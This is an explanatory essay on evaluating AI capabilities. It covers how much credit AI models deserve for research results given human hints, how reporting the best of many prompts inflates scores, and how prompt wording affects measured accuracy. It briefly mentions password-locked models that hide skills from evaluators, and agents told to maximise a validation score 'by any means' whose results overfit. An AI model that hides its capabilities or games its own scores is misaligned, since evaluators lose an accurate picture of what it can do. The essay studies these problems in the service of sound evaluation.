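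Evaluators should also use a realistic amount of computing. Huang and Yang's results with and without hints suggest that money can partly replace expertise, since a user who doesn't know which method to suggest can pay for more attempts. An evaluator who stops after a few cheap runs may miss what a patient user with a larger budget would get. The British AI Security Institute's practice of trying many prompts partly addresses this, but the number and length of the attempts also matter.

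### Problems that nobody had solved

Nobody knows the answer to an open research problem, so nobody can put it in the prompt. This is an even better safeguard than Pfungst's blind tests of Clever Hans. But a mathematician can still supply a method or most of a proof, so to judge what the model did, we depend largely on what the people involved say they contributed.

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson described getting help from GPT-5 with a proof in quantum complexity theory (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the model's suggestion was wrong, Aaronson explained how he knew, and it tried again. After a few rounds it produced something useful. Aaronson compared this to working with a graduate student and thought the model could help someone who otherwise knew what they were doing. An expert's explanation of why one idea fails can also rule out many others, so the model's final suggestion was partly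 Aaronson's work.

By November 2026, some authors described a very different division of labour. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. In a network where each link has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. A known method could already find one in time proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices, and the best method without them was very slightly slower.

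Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The authors then verified, simplified and clarified the work.

I can't think of a better published example of a prompt revealing a skill. The researchers did supply the question, and it contained some information. Asking for a method without random choices suggests that one exists, and the known random method was a reason to think so. But knowing what to look for was clearly not enough, because other researchers had the same information for decades, and Aaronson mentions that his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on the problem.

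The statement is also fairly credible because academics usually get credit for their ideas, and these authors gave up most of that credit. Still, "minimal" could mean anything from a request to keep trying to a suggestion that turned out to be crucial. As the olympiad hints show, even a very short suggestion can save a lot of searching. The prompts and transcripts would show how much help the model got better than any summary of them.

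Other statements from 2026 are similar. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson mentions an improved result on shadow tomography, a way of learning about quantum states from few measurements. The researchers said its main ideas came from ChatGPT 5.6-Sol-Pro.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, sorts AI research into levels of autonomy. At the highest level, the AI works for hours or days, but the researcher reviews its progress and corrects its course. The researcher may also start it off with partial results, failed strategies and promising directions, or with only a well-posed question. Knowing that a project was at this level therefore doesn't tell us whether the human supplied the decisive idea.

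Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Kretschmer's own statement names the model and lists what it did, such as looking for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. To help readers judge the model's skill, authors would also need to list what they told it, including any methods they suggested or ruled out.

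In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit people for what remains, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive reformulation. By this standard, Huang and Yang get no credit for suggesting induction for the olympiad problem, because Gemini later solved it without the suggestion. One advantage of the proposal is that evaluators can test it by removing the human's suggestion and running the model again.

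Outsiders often can't tell whether a result shows a model's own skill or the help it was given. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of quantum computers, using its own research software and an internal Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know what role the software played compared with the model. The software may have done little more than restart the model when it got stuck, or it may have contained detailed advice on how to attack such problems. Running the same model without the software would help distinguish these possibilities, but only people with access to both can make that comparison.

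AGMAI, a group of mathematicians, objects to this lack of access for broader reasons. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which the group published, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It also points out that people can now use AI to produce mathematical arguments they can't understand or verify. That is a serious problem for mathematics, but it is also evidence that the arguments came from the model, since someone who can't follow a proof is unlikely to have put its main ideas into the prompt.

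## Reporting the best of many prompts: how selection inflates scores

Kojima and colleagues published scores for all 16 sentences they tried. Other researchers try dozens of prompts and report only the best score. That score is usually too high, even if none of the prompts contains any help, because the top prompt usually owes part of its score to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

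### Fifty equally good prompts

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with each of 50 prompts, and an evaluator tests every prompt on 100 questions. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest upward error among the 50 scores averages about 2.25 standard errors, or 10 points. The evaluator should therefore expect the highest-scoring prompt to score about 80%, although all the prompts are equally good.

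The gap grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks as the test gets longer:

| Prompts tried | Questions | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70% |
| 10 | 100 | 77% |
| 50 | 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 84% |
| 50 | 400 | 75% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 71% |

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't favour any one prompt. If the errors have correlation ρ, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 10 points to 5. If all fifty prompts always led to the same answers, there would be no gap.

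An evaluator can estimate the gap without knowing the correlation, as Marchenko and Somov (2026) did in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They repeatedly drew a new test at random from their existing questions and recalculated each prompt's gain over a simple starting prompt. Each time, they subtracted the prompt's gain on the original test, which left only chance variation, and recorded the largest remainder. With 36 prompts, the largest remainder averaged 2.7 points on a test of spotting toxic comments. The best prompt's gain on that test was 1.9 points, less than chance alone would produce on average. Both figures measure accuracy on whichever group of comments the model judged least accurately, which is noisier than accuracy on the whole test. On a test of spotting contradictions, the best gain was larger than chance could explain.

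The simplest remedy is to test the winning prompt on new questions. Lucky answers on the old questions don't raise its expected score on new ones, so in the first example that score is 70% again. This removes the selection bias, but the result is still noisy, with a standard error of 4.6 points on 100 new questions.

### How choosing a prompt leaks the answers

If someone writes 50 prompts without seeing the answer key and an evaluator uses the key to choose one, only the choice can pass on information about the key. Choosing one of M prompts passes on at most log₂ M bits, or about 5.6 bits for 50 prompts, however long the prompts are.

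Information adds up over repeated rounds, so ten rounds that each keep the best of 50 rewrites can pass on 56 bits. A search that receives scores gets more information, because each score on 100 questions has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. GEPA's written explanations can carry far more.

Someone can work out a whole answer key from scores alone. With 100 yes-or-no questions, they could submit a prompt that dictates "yes" to all of them, then change one answer at a time. Each new score shows whether the change was right, so after 101 scores they know every answer.

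Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on how much bias such leaks can cause:

|average error of the reported score| ≤ σ √(2I)

Here σ measures the chance variation in each score, and I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice of which one to report, in nats. If the evaluator chooses the prompt before seeing any scores, I is zero and so is the bias. Choosing the best of 50 equally good prompts uses ln 50 = 3.91 nats, which is the same as 5.6 bits. The bias is then at most 4.58 × √(2 × 3.91), or about 12.8 points, compared with the 10 points calculated directly. (This treats the errors as normally distributed. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the strict limit is about 13.6 points.)

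The formula also covers searches too complicated to analyse directly, such as those in which each prompt depends on earlier results. For ten rounds of 50 rewrites, the information *I* can reach 39 nats and the limit on inflation is about 40 points, which is no help because a model with 70% accuracy can't be overrated by more than 30. With 10,000 questions, the limit falls to 4 points. A search that uses twice as much information about the answers needs twice as many questions to keep the same guarantee.

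### Why reused tests have often held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently without badly inflating their scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes a study of over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When other researchers built new versions of old image-recognition tests, accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress mostly held.

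One explanation is that researchers mainly respond to clear improvements on the previous record, and records reveal little about the answers. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a test reports several scores, because many more submissions can then be the best on at least one of them. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it received separate scores for each task, this rose to 95%. The attack was deliberate, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary developers do the same by accident.

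Another reason may be that most successful strategies are simple, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, guided by validation scores. Another agent summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent given only that summary and the training data largely matched the original results. The first agent did as well when it was told only whether each attempt beat its previous best as when it was given full scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which self-improving systems learn only whether the evaluator accepted a change.

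When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved results scored over 10% better on that data than on held-out data. This gap disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary.

These results are less reassuring for prompt searches than they look, because the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, while Lumer and colleagues' search for better research prompts used 24.

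### How much prompt searches overstate their gains

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation. They let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. After 20 rounds with the same 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' questions, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

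They also ran GEPA with 16 validation questions on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Half of the TREC gain was real, but almost none of the other gains were. With 256 validation questions, the two kinds of gain differed by at most 3 points. These results don't undermine the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which they measured on separate test sets.

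Hu and Tang found that a small audit removes the average bias. In the runs with 16 questions, the audit used 64 new questions, each answered once with the starting instruction and once with an instruction from late in the search. This took a tenth as much computation as the search. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, and they calculate that confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

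Selection can also hide how much data a result required. Around 2020, researchers who reported that language models could do new tasks from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-3, on recalling facts with five examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower when they also chose the wording using only those five examples than when they used the best wording. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Perez, Kiela and Cho seem to have picked the best wording using the same facts they scored it on, so luck may explain part of the 5 to 7 points.

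### How much wording matters

A search can gain a lot only if scores vary from prompt to prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after "Answer". Across 53 tasks, the best and worst of ten formats typically differed by 7.5 points, and in one case by 76. Format could also change which of two models did better. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, another format reversed their order by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

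Sclar and colleagues call their spreads lower bounds because they tried only ten formats for each task. But luck also inflates a spread, by raising the best score and lowering the worst. With 1,000 questions, 70% accuracy and independent errors, the best and worst scores of ten equally good formats would differ by about 4.5 points. Chance may therefore explain much of the typical spread, though not the spread of 76 points.

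In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with up to a few hundred wordings for each task. One model ranked first on a task under one wording and ninth under another that meant the same. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B averaged 17% across wordings but scored 74% with the best one. Luck can't explain the gap, because with 100 questions per wording, the best of 240 equally good wordings would reach only about 28% by chance. An evaluator who tried one or two typical wordings would have badly underestimated this model.

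Some of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. A common way to mark multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities a model gives to the options, without reading what it writes. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Judging written answers also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

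Liu and Chu (2026) offer a possible reason in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They found that the template usually affects a model's raw next-token scores more than the question does, so a marking method based on those scores would pick up a lot of irrelevant variation.

The average score can stay steady, though, while many individual answers change. In a sample of answers that people checked for Hua and colleagues, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from a difficult science test. Such changes mostly cancel out over a long test, but on a short one, a search over many prompts can easily find one that scores well by luck.

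Studies from 2026 disagree about how much sensitivity remains:

- Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models trained further on example answers, and when the prompt included solved examples.
- *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews earlier work and concludes that training models to follow instructions raises their average score but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.
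- *Brittlebench* reports that changing words or adding context lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open models.
- *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites research in which even strong open models did much worse under their worst wording. The worst of many scores is also partly bad luck.

Overall, early studies probably exaggerated the problem, but it hasn't disappeared. None of these findings covers the strongest models of late 2026.

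### Two questions that the best score confuses

Someone who asks how good a model is may want to know how well it does with the best available prompt, or with the prompts people ordinarily write. The best prompt's score matters to a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, and Mizrahi and colleagues advise such a company to check the winning prompt on new examples. If a company's customers will write their own prompts, it needs an average over many wordings. Falcon-7B's best score of 74% would badly mislead that company, even if the prompt scored as well on new rhymes.

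Measurements of inflation can also include real differences between prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts for 11 models on difficult mathematics and law questions, and found that the best prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value. That value is a weighted average over all the prompts on a shortlist, but a prompt that scores 30% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 20%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average, and part of the 1 to 3 points reflects real differences between the best prompt and a typical one.

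### What to report, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to report how many prompts were tried. A reader who knows the number can calculate a rough upper limit on the inflation, but not its actual size, because fifty near-copies inflate the best score less than fifty different prompts do. Automatic searches can log every prompt, but people who try out wordings by hand rarely keep count.

Another remedy is to show how the expected best score depends on the number of prompts tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed this for the settings that researchers adjust when they train a model. If F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored less than v, the expected best of n random trials is:

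Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ], summed over the different scores v

Suppose four prompts scored 60, 65, 70 and 75. The expected score of one random prompt is 67.5, and the estimate for the better of two is 70.6. That estimate is slightly too low because it allows the same prompt to be drawn twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method is biased and derived an unbiased estimate, which here averages over the six pairs of different prompts and gives 71.7.

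Such a curve requires no extra trials, and it can change a conclusion. In one of Dodge and colleagues' examples, a simple classifier did better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but worse when each had more. The winner's curse still inflates the curve, though. For the 50 equally good prompts, it would climb from 70% to 80%, so the evaluator also needs scores on new questions. The curve also assumes random trials, so it doesn't suit a search like GEPA, which builds on its earlier results.

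Reporting the whole distribution of scores answers both questions, but it multiplies the cost of testing by the number of prompts. Sclar and colleagues reduced that cost by testing each format on only some of the questions and concentrating on the formats most likely to be best or worst. Testing 320 formats this way on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

Comparisons between models need equal search budgets. If one developer tries 50 prompts and a rival tries one, the first developer's model can appear to be 10 points ahead when the two are equally good. Using the same prompt for every model doesn't solve this, because the prompt may suit one model better than the others. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that clearly helped the model they were built for, Gemma 3 12B, on its worst-scoring group. None of the four clearly helped that group on two other models, and two clearly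 did harm on at least one of those models.

Hu and Tang gave GEPA a budget of 1,000 model runs, each on one question. With 16 validation questions, it could try many prompts but measured each one poorly. With 256, it found only three candidate prompts before the runs ran out. A fair comparison should therefore fix, before the search begins, both the number of runs and the number of questions whose answers the search may use.

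### The danger of stopping too early

Fixing the number of prompts makes comparisons fair, but an evaluator can then miss a real skill. If one prompt in a hundred brings out a dangerous skill, 50 random prompts will all miss it 61% of the time, and an evaluator needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Skills in the password-locked models were far harder to find than that, since almost nothing but the password worked.

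A test on new problems corrects for the winner's curse however many prompts were tried, so evaluators don't need to search less. An evaluator looking for dangerous skills can try 100,000 prompts and run the best one on new problems. If it still succeeds, the search was worth it. The main difficulty is writing new problems and keeping them secret, which is expensive when each one takes an expert several days. An evaluator with only 20 such problems may have to accept a noisy result. It makes sense to treat an uncertain success as a warning, because a false alarm leads to more testing, while a missed skill may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

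For some kinds of misuse, the best of many attempts is the right thing to measure. Someone breaking into a computer system can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so they can keep trying prompts on the same target until one does. If each prompt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 50 prompts will succeed 99.5% of the time, so reporting only the 10% average would greatly understate the threat. Someone trying to make a poison from a model's instructions may have no safe way to check them, so the success rate of a single answer matters much more in that case.
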